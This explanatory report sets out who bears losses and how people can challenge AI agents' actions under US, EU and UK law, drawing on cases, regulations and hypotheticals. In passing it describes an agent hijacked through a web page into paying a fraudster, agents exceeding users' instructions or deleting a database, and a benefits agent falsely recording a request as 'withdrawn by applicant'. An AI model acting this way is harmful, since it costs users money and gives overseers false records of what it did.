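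US contract law had a rule for this long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, notes that most states have adopted UETA, but New York has not. Under UETA, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The drafters' comments explain that a program is a tool of the person who uses it, and that people generally answer for the results of using their tools. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, upholds these contracts as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

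Agency law, which governs people who act for others, makes it hard for a user to blame an AI agent. If a human assistant orders something the employer had forbidden, the employer can sometimes escape the contract by showing that the assistant had no authority and that the seller had no reason to think otherwise. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, classes a program as an instrument rather than a representative, so a malfunction has the same consequences for the user as that of any other instrument.

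Under UETA, someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's program, such as ordering 11 shirts instead of one, can cancel if the program gave no chance to correct it. The buyer must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This provision may not help when an agent makes the error. It covers errors by an individual, though a user could argue that the agent's error counts as their own. Most checkout pages also show a summary before payment, even if only the agent sees it.

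### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia had to decide whether a company answers for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of getting their tickets. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip.

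Air Canada refused to pay. By the tribunal's summary, it argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this, reasoning that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that a customer has no reason to check one against the other. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

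The decision came from a body that handles small claims, so other courts don't have to follow it, and the chatbot only gave wrong information. The reasoning still extends easily to a deployer whose agent deals with the public. It is less favorable to users, because if an airline can't deny responsibility for its software, a customer who sends an agent to the airline's website probably can't deny responsibility for what the agent does there.

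In later US rulings, who is responsible for software's actions has depended on the statute in question. In Amazon v. Perplexity, the appeals court treated the Assistant as the user's tool, but only under hacking law. In Mobley v. Workday (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The judge reasoned that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, so Workday could be liable as their representative. That early ruling decided only whether the case could continue, but it supports the argument that a provider does more than sell a tool.

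An older case from Singapore, Quoine v B2C2 (2020), shows how hard it can be to escape a deal made by software. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the contracts were valid. Because the program had no knowledge of its own, the judges considered what its programmer knew when writing it and found no intent to exploit such a fault. That program always did the same thing in the same circumstances, but an agent's provider can't foresee its steps in that way, so another court might well reason differently about an agent.

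### US rules on borrowed authority

Even if contract law requires a user to pay the airline, payment rules may still let the user get the money back through the bank.

Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. If a thief uses a customer's card, the customer's loss is capped at $50 if they report it within two days of discovery, and at $500 if they report it within 60 days. After 60 days there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised.

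Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or password, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. According to the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable when a relative or co-worker goes beyond the authority given.

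Notice that an agent is no longer authorized has to reach the bank. If a user disconnects the agent in the provider's app on Monday but doesn't tell the bank until Wednesday, the user may still bear the loss from a transfer that goes through on Tuesday.

Arguing that the exclusion can't apply to an agent because an agent isn't a "person" probably doesn't help the user. The provider is an organisation, which the regulation does count as a person, and it may hold the credentials. If the agent is just the user's tool, then the user started the transfer, so it was never unauthorised.

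Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and the card issuer has to prove that the use was authorised. But the authority can be actual, implied or apparent. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives a merchant good reason to believe that someone else may use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder who had accepted $25 a month to let another person use the account couldn't claim that the charges were unauthorised.

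Regulation Z also lets credit cardholders dispute a charge for something that they or a person they designated did not accept, or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Regulation E doesn't give debit card users this right.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers wire transfers and payment orders from businesses. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from a law firm that advises payment companies, explains the main rule. A bank and its customer agree in advance on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it. The customer can still recover the money by proving that whoever caused the payment neither handled the customer's payments nor gained access through a source the customer controlled. A company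 that had given its agent the payment codes would have great difficulty proving this.

### Nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes an agent that plans a family vacation on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

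Suppose the user asked for flights on June 12, but the agent booked them for June 19 at a cost of $1,800. Travellers can cancel many US bookings within 24 hours, but the user didn't notice the mistake until a week later.

| How the agent paid | Main rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Regulation E | The user bears the $1,800, having given the agent access and not told the bank to stop it |
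| Credit card | Regulation Z | Probably the same, though a billing dispute might shift the loss to the airline |
| Ordinary transfer from a personal account | Regulation E | The same as a debit card |
| Wire transfer, or a payment order from a business | Article 4A | The user bears it if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |

The user's best chance, though not a good one, is the credit card dispute. The airline delivered valid tickets for the date in the order. The user could say that nobody in the family accepted them, and the airline could reply that the agent accepted them on the family's behalf. Goodwin expects users to file disputes anyway when they simply dislike an agent's choice. If they succeed, the merchant in practice pays for a mistake it had no part in, and a merchant with many such disputes risks penalties or losing card processing.

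The result also depends on when the user gave approval. ChatGPT Wallet currently shows the user each purchase before making it, so a user who approved flights on June 19 would have almost no grounds to dispute them. The trip is a hard case when the user approves only a budget and leaves the rest to the agent.

### How settled is this?

Goodwin calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". It says that someone who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows unless they had notified the bank or the bank broke its own security procedure. The Consumer Bankers Association is less sure, even though its members would benefit from Goodwin's answer. It asks whether a customer who connects an agent has "provided" an access device, and says it is unclear, at best, whether connecting one creates authority under Regulation Z.

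Goodwin is probably right about honest mistakes, such as choosing the wrong weekend. Regulation E makes the consumer pay when a trusted relative exceeds the consumer's instructions, and it is hard to see why consumers would be treated more generously when software does the same.

Liability is much less clear when an agent is hijacked. Suppose an attacker uses a web page to trick the agent into sending $1,800 to a fake travel agency. The user never gave the attacker any authority, and Regulation E protects people when a thief obtains their cards or codes through fraud. But this attacker only steered an agent that already had them. If the agent paid by credit card, the user could at least dispute the charge because the tickets never arrived.

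Bankers have told Congress much the same. In Rep. Bill Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute says that these questions are "just beginning to be investigated and considered". Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation.

Banks are setting their own rules on responsibility in customer agreements. In a version from May, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they had appointed, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law forbade it. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) extended this approach to AI from November 24. It allows the bank to treat a request made through a third-party AI tool as if it came directly from the customer,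 and to block such tools.

Bank terms that put an AI agent's losses on the customer can't remove the protections behind Regulation E, because federal law doesn't let consumers waive them. But those protections depend on whether the customer gave the agent authority, and the terms help a bank argue that the customer did. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers.

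Other banks would rather keep agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in to accounts or make transactions, though customers can still give some services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block them. *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a later change to Citi's user agreement. The liability worry is real, but banks have another reason to object. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

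### The claim against the agent provider

If the bank and the airline both refuse, the user can turn to the agent's provider. Goodwin sees the real legal risk here, because the payment statutes don't cover a dispute between a user and a provider whose agent misread the request. Courts would have to apply ordinary contract and negligence principles case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

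Who answers for the mistake depends heavily on how the instruction was worded. If the user picked June 12 from a calendar in the provider's app and the agent booked June 19, the provider has little defense. If the user wrote "next weekend" on a Wednesday, many people would share the agent's reading.

Conditions that nobody mentioned are harder still. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could say that any traveller wants a connection they can catch. A court might agree, but a provider can't list every such condition in advance. The provider could make the user read and accept the terms before each purchase, which would reduce disputes but defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

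Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that users would pursue small claims in significant numbers, because of the cost and because many online services require arbitration and forbid class actions. They also doubted that users could negotiate better terms. If a provider's terms cap its liability at the fees paid over the past year, as is typical, a user on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240 of the $1,800, assuming a court enforced the cap.

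Wagman reports that OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet leave merchants responsible for delivery and returns and preserve cardholders' existing dispute rights. A user whose agent booked a flight for the wrong weekend would therefore have to go back to the airline and the bank.

Product liability law offers little more, because it mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and US courts are generally reluctant to extend it to purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for the price of a useless ticket. A consumer protection agency could act if a provider had advertised its agent deceptively, though agencies rarely pursue a case over one family's flights.

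### The same trip in Europe

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK has nearly the same rules, with a limit of £35.

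PSD2 has no equivalent of Regulation E's exclusion for people the customer gave a card to. A European whose agent broke a spending limit could therefore argue more easily that they never consented to the payment. The bank might answer that giving an agent the login details was grossly negligent. Neither argument has much bearing on the family's case, because they let the agent spend up to $5,000 on travel and so probably consented to paying an airline $1,800, even though the agent bought the wrong thing with it.

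Other related European rules don't cover this case either. Payers can reclaim some authorised payments within eight weeks if they agreed without knowing the exact amount and the merchant then took more than they could reasonably expect, but the price here was fair. In the UK, a credit card issuer shares liability for a merchant's breach of contract or misrepresentation on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, but the airline kept to its contract. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases doesn't cover flights.

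European law usually requires banks to check two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and to tie the approval of an online payment to its amount and payee. An agent can't easily meet these requirements without its user. If the bank didn't require the identity check, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently.

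PSD2 also already has rules for companies that start payments from a customer's bank account. They need a licence and insurance or a similar guarantee. If such a company causes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company. If these rules applied to an agent provider, the customer wouldn't have to work out which firm had failed. But they cover only unauthorised payments, so they would help with a hijacked agent and not with the trip.

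### What the card networks add

Card networks have long protected cardholders more than US law requires. The major networks promise zero liability for unauthorised transactions and offer extra grounds for a chargeback. They fund these protections partly through fees that merchants pay. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that new payment systems, including ones based on stablecoins, may lack these protections. An agent told to find the lowest price might choose such a system without the user understanding the difference.

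In 2026, Visa and Mastercard issued rules or guidance for agent payments. According to Goodwin, Visa requires a company that lets users buy through agents to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated and keep records of each transaction. Following these rules probably protects the company from network fines, but it can still face a claim that its agent exceeded the user's instructions.

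In the trip example, Visa's controls would help only if they included the travel dates, since the purchase was within budget and from a real airline. The records might help more. If the provider has to keep the instruction "June 12" and the user can get the record, the provider can't easily claim later that the user was vague.

Zero liability doesn't help, because the payment was authorised. A card company would have to cover the agent's mistake, as American Express has reportedly offered to do for some agent errors. Such cover would suit the trip well, but the card company sets the terms, such as which agents qualify, and can usually change them.

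### Proposals for moving the loss

Wagman argues that the parties should know in advance who pays when an agent stays within its spending limit but misses what the user wanted. One way to choose is to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If mistakes happen with probability p and cost L, a precaution costing c is worthwhile when

c < p × L

Suppose one booking in 50 has a wrong date. For $1,800 flights, the expected loss is 0.02 × $1,800 = $36 per booking. The provider could prevent most of it by showing the user the dates before any nonrefundable purchase, which takes the user a few seconds. That is a reason to hold the provider responsible, but the user could also have read the airline's confirmation email within 24 hours, with about as little effort. Applying the test after a loss would just start another argument. It would work better as a fixed rule, such as making the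 provider bear the loss on any nonrefundable purchase it didn't first show to the user.

Wagman models such a rule on the switch to chip cards. The card networks made whichever party had not adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could use signed mandates. The provider would pay for the flights if it sent no mandate stating the travel dates, and the airline would pay if it ignored a mandate it was sent. The rule fails if the agent wrote June 19 into the mandate and the user approved it without noticing, because every company would have done what the rule required and the family would still bear the loss.

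Wagman also proposes a duty of loyalty, like those that apply to brokers and financial advisers. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through its wallet at launch, but a provider that later earns commissions from merchants would have a conflict of interest that users can't see. In human agency law, an estate agent paid by the seller must tell the buyer and get the buyer's consent. A duty of loyalty could matter for the hotel 40 minutes from the beach, if the hotel had paid for its ranking. It wouldn't help with the flights, since the agent gained nothing by picking the wrong weekend. A duty of care, like the one in the AI AGENT Act draft, fits a plain mistake better.

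Insurance becomes possible once it is clear who would otherwise pay. If the agent makes an error one time in 50, cover for the flights would cost at least $36 plus the insurer's expenses. At one time in ten, it would cost at least $180, which few travellers would pay. Insurers prefer losses that happen independently, but a faulty model update could put thousands of families on the wrong flight in the same week. Insurance might suit providers better than users, because a provider can correct the model and earn a lower premium.

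### The case for existing law and contract

The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new US legislation is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. Congress set the basic rules for electronic payments in 1978, and the card networks added private rules that they could revise as technology changed. The association suggests private rules that bind everyone in an agent transaction, including developers and merchants. Agents are changing quickly, so a statute passed now could lock in a division of losses that makes little sense in three years. Regulators can also use existing bans on unfair and deceptive practices, for example against a provider that hides whose interests its agent serves.

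Wagman accepts that private standards work well for identity and payment data, where everyone gains from a common format. They are weaker on liability, because every company writing them would prefer that someone else bear the loss. Users currently bear most of these losses but have little say in the standards. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

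Under existing law, the family with tickets for June 19 has a weak card dispute and a claim that may cost more to pursue than they could recover. Card networks could fix this through their own rules, without waiting for Congress. They could allow a chargeback when an agent departs from a recorded instruction, and charge the refund to the agent's provider instead of the airline. Visa could identify the provider because it already requires providers to register.

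## How can a person challenge what an agent did?

A card dispute can return a buyer's money, but some people need a different result, such as a rejected application reopened or a false statement corrected. Many of them have never used the agent that caused the problem, and some don't know an agent was involved.

### What a challenge needs

Suppose a letting company uses an agent to sort rental applications, and the agent rejects an applicant because it misread a payslip. The applicant can get the mistake corrected only if six conditions are met.

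| Part | What the tenant needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message saying that an agent rejected the application, with a reference number | The tenant assumes that somebody else got the flat |
| Reasons and records | The income figure the agent used and the payslip it read | The tenant can't show that the figure was wrong |
| Route for complaint | A form or address that accepts challenges | The tenant argues with the same agent |
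| Reviewer with power | A person who can see the records and reverse the rejection | A support worker apologises and changes nothing |
| Deadline | A date by which the company must answer | The answer comes after the flat has gone |
| Remedy | The application reopened, or compensation | The company admits the mistake and the tenant still has nothing |

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that companies set up an appeal unit separate from the team behind the original decision, and that people be able to take their case to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Companies shouldn't be able to choose which cases a reviewer hears or withhold the record. Appeals should also lead to changes in policy. This matters because an agent that misreads a certain payslip format will probably reject every tenant who sends a payslip in that format.

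Developers have so far built few ways to challenge an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of technical work on agents, found only one clear case of contestability, which came from general design research rather than a working agent. According to the review, people who receive no notice and no identifier for an action also can't find the process for contesting it.

### Do explanations and appeals correct mistakes?

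A company can explain a rejection by describing what would have changed it, for example, "We would have accepted you with €300 more in monthly income." Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It helps someone who plans to apply again, but not the tenant with the misread payslip, who already earns enough.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which means finding out what to change to get a better result, from contestation, which means getting the existing decision overturned. If a lender refuses a loan because the applicant's neighbours often default, the applicant could move house or argue that the lender shouldn't consider the neighbourhood. Contesting the decision requires evidence about how the lender made it, which lenders have little incentive to supply.

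An agent's recommendation is harder to challenge when an employee makes the final decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that the person affected then also needs to understand how the employee used the recommendation. An explanation of the model would not show, for example, whether the employee reread a payslip or clicked "reject" without opening it.

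We have learned more from experiments about how people feel about appeals than about whether appeals fix errors. In 2020, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several ways of appealing against automated moderation on social media. None led people to rate the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy than when there was no appeal. But these ratings don't show how many mistakes an appeal process corrects, since people could be annoyed by an effective process or treated politely by one that corrects nothing. A more useful test would be to plant known errors in a set of decisions and count how many are corrected on appeal.

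Cost also keeps people from appealing. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds that many people lack the legal and technical resources to appeal, and suggests standard complaint templates, platforms for reporting harm, and group actions. Group actions suit complaints about agents particularly well, since the same software can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases that are each too small to take to court individually.

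### Customers and outsiders

A user has a contract with the agent provider, but someone whom an agent refuses or misdescribes often has no contract with anyone involved.

| | User of an agent | Person refused by a deployer's agent | Person misdescribed in an AI search answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to approach first | The provider, the merchant or the bank | The deployer | The search company |
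| Main legal basis | Contract, consumer and payment law | Data protection, discrimination law, and administrative law for public bodies | Data protection and defamation |
| Usual difficulty | Proving the instruction, often over a small sum | Finding out that an agent was involved | Keeping the answer corrected |

Outsiders should usually start with the deployer even if another company built the agent, because only the deployer can reverse its own decision.

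### Access and human review under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights against organisations that use their personal data, even if they have no contract with those organisations. Under Article 15, a person can ask for a copy of that data. The organisation has one month to reply, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

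Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it or the law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. For decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15 also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

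Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In the SCHUFA case (2023), a German credit agency calculated people's scores, and banks used them to decide on loans. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent that ranks job applicants could fall under Article 22 if the employer nearly always follows its ranking.

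The other ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), concerned a woman who was refused a phone contract because an automated credit check had rated her financially unreliable. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports that the company refused to explain, partly to protect its trade secrets. The court confirmed that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

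This kind of explanation is harder to give for an agent, because its steps can vary and its account of its reasons is unreliable. The most useful explanation is probably an extract from the tool log showing which payslip the agent opened, what income it recorded and which rule it applied.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions. An employer can avoid the article by having an employee genuinely review each case, though a routine click shouldn't count. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues more broadly that focusing on the algorithm ignores the setting in which people use it. For example, a tenant might learn how an AI agent weighs income but not that the letting company tells its staff never to overrule it.

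The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), the changes would have let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, and given companies more grounds to refuse access requests. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among member states dropped the change to Article 22, which covers automated decisions. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament must settle its own position before it can negotiate with them, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament's talks paused because its largest group was split. Until the institutions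 agree, the existing rights continue to apply.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

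Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when an employee makes the final decision. But it gives no right to a new decision and sets no deadline for the explanation. It also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. BEUC wants deployers to explain such decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short, fixed time if they refuse a request.

Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the text of Article 85, authorities take complaints into account in their surveillance work, but the article doesn't require them to resolve the individual's case. Equality bodies and similar institutions may be more useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Under the European Union's July amendments,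 these bodies can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

The amendments also make it unclear when Article 86 takes effect. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act began to apply generally on August 2, 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. But the right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2, 2027, so a deployer could plausibly defend refusing an explanation before then.

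Older systems may remain outside these rules for longer. The exemption described earlier for systems already on the market covers the whole Act, so it probably removes the right to an explanation as well as the logging duties.

### Why shirts and code usually fall outside

A user whose agent bought an unwanted shirt could argue that Article 22 of the GDPR applies, because the order created a contract and so had a legal effect. But Article 22 is mainly about decisions that an organisation makes about a person, and this agent was placing an order on the user's behalf. If the argument succeeded, the agent provider would have to review the order, but the shop still wouldn't have to refund it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't help either, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III, which doesn't include ordinary shopping.

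These rules apply even less to a faulty code change. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company has no GDPR rights of its own, because the law protects individuals. Customers whose data is lost may have rights, but the company can't use those rights to challenge the agent's action.

A shirt buyer in the EU can still use the ordinary right of access, which applies whether or not there was an automated decision. The buyer can ask the agent provider for the stored conversation, including the words "do not buy it", and could then use it in a complaint to the shop or the bank.

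### What UK regulators expect

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, issued guidance for businesses on March 9, 2026. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, 2026) covers agents that answer customers' questions, process refunds or recommend products. A business is responsible for what its agent does even if another company designed or supplied it (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The business should also consider labelling the agent if customers might otherwise be misled into thinking they are dealing with a person.

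If an agent wrongly tells a customer that a faulty kettle can't be returned, the shop can't send the customer to the software supplier. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, but the consumer law behind it is. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its annual global turnover, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), which gives companies a strong reason to fix a fault that affects many customers. But the CMA chooses which cases to pursue and doesn't settle individual disputes, so the kettle's owner still has to complain to the shop or go to court.

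The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has advice for organisations using agents whose decisions could have legal or similarly significant effects on people. According to Inside Privacy's summary, organisations should tell people that they use such a system, let them contest its decisions and allow meaningful human intervention. UK law now permits solely automated decisions more widely than the GDPR does, as long as these safeguards are in place, so the quality of the human review matters even more.

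Some organisations don't realise that the safeguards apply to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and, according to Chambers, found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment without recognising it. An employer that believes its staff make the decisions is unlikely to tell a rejected applicant how to challenge an automated one. NAVEX reports that the ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until May 29. ICO (2026) announced plans for separate guidance on agents in 2026/27.

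### False answers in AI search

An AI search answer can harm someone who has never used the product. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI-generated search summary. The summary included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River said it had lost customers as a result.

Courts have reached different results in such cases. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong, and the host hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any loss. Also in 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. Grok had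 posted the claim publicly on X. Wolf River is arguably in a stronger position than the radio host, because it says its customers believed the answer and acted on it.

Someone who finds a false answer can take the following steps:

1. Save the exact question, the answer, the time and any links, since the system may answer differently the next day.
2. Check the linked pages. If one contains the error, its owner can correct it, and the search answer may change once the search engine reads the page again.
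3. If the pages are accurate, the error came from the AI system, and the search company has to deal with it. Google and OpenAI both have forms for legal or privacy requests.
4. Ask the question again in several different wordings, because a fix may work for only one of them.

Article 16 of the GDPR also gives people in the EU a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. The company has one month to respond, as it does for an access request. Businesses don't have this right and must rely mainly on defamation or competition law.

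Correcting a language model is harder than correcting a database entry. In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block it in a way that would also hide other information about the person. In 2025, noyb supported a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. ChatGPT stopped producing the claim once it began searching the web for information about people, but noyb argued that the false data could still be inside the model. A reliable block on the claim would probably matter more to the man than what the model stores, but he can't check whether the block works for every question a stranger might ask.

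### A cancelled benefit request

Suppose Elena applies for housing benefit in an EU city where people have one month to object to an official decision, as they usually do in Germany. The benefits office uses an agent to collect documents. Elena uploads a photo of her payslip, but the agent can't read it and sends a reminder to an old email address. It then marks her request as "withdrawn by applicant" and cancels her interview.

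Elena receives a letter on January 12, 2027. It says she has withdrawn her request and tells her how to object, but it doesn't mention an agent. On January 19, she asks the office for her data and a human review.

| What Elena can demand | From whom | By when | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her request reopened with its original date | The benefits office, through a formal objection | She must object by February 12 | The office says that she withdrew, so there is no decision to review |
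| Her data, including the agent's log entries about her | The benefits office, under Article 15 of the GDPR | February 19, or April 19 if the office extends the deadline | The reply comes after the deadline for objecting |
| A review by a person | The benefits office, under Article 22 or the national law that allows automated decisions | The same dates | The office says that an employee approved the closure |
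| An explanation of the agent's role | The benefits office, under Article 86 of the AI Act | No deadline | The office says that its system isn't yet classed as high-risk |
| An investigation | The data protection authority | News of progress within three months of her complaint | The authority can enforce data protection law but can't award the benefit |

Elena should object before she has the evidence, because even an on-time reply to her access request would arrive a week after the deadline for objecting. She can say that she never withdrew the request, attach the payslip again and add further reasons once she has the records. If the letter hadn't explained how to object, she would usually have had a year to do so under German law.

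Elena has no contract with the company that supplied the agent, though that company may hold the log. Usually, the supplier handles her data on behalf of the office and must help the office answer her. If the office did not arrange to get the detailed logs, or the supplier has deleted them, Elena may receive only the words "withdrawn by applicant", which is the false statement she wants to challenge. Her best evidence is then her copy of the payslip and any upload confirmation.

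If the office says that an employee approved the closure, Elena can ask what the employee checked. An employee who approved 300 closures in an hour can't have read the files, but Elena's own records won't show the other 299. The data protection authority can ask the office for the records of those closures.

Elena's case would be weaker if the agent had cancelled only the interview. National law may not treat a cancelled appointment as a decision she can object to, and the cancellation may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover systems that decide on public benefits, but a system that only schedules meetings could be exempt as a narrow administrative tool. She would have to ask the office for another appointment and for written confirmation that the delay won't affect her claim.

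If the reviewer reopens the request with its original date, Elena can receive the benefit for the weeks she lost. This payment won't cover a late fee from her landlord, so she would need to file a separate and slower compensation claim for that. The office should also search for other requests that the agent closed after failing to read a photo, because some of those applicants will have believed the letter and never objected.

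## What should an institution settle before adopting agents, and do suppliers give it the answers?

Elena's complaint would be easier to settle if the benefits office had decided in advance who checks the agent's work and how to get its logs from the supplier. Singapore's government and the World Economic Forum have published guidance on such decisions, and NIST has started work on standards for agent identity and authorisation. All of it is voluntary, and an institution still has to fill in most of the names, deadlines and limits itself.

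### Singapore's framework

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. The current version, 1.5, dates from May 20 and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It is meant for organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework covers four areas: limiting risks at the start, keeping people accountable, technical controls and user responsibility.

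To limit the risks, an institution asks how much damage an agent could do and how likely a mistake is. The damage could be greater if the agent can see sensitive data, change records or take irreversible actions. Mistakes are more likely if the agent plans its own steps or reads material from outside. An agent also counts as riskier if its supplier reveals little about how it works. IMDA accepts that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some jobs better.

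Before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests, the business software company Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

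Sorting actions by risk and reversibility is difficult. Dayos counts access requests as low-risk and changes to permissions as high-risk, although granting an access request usually changes somebody's permissions. It also treats a password reset as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the new password to an impostor, a second reset can't undo what the impostor has already read.

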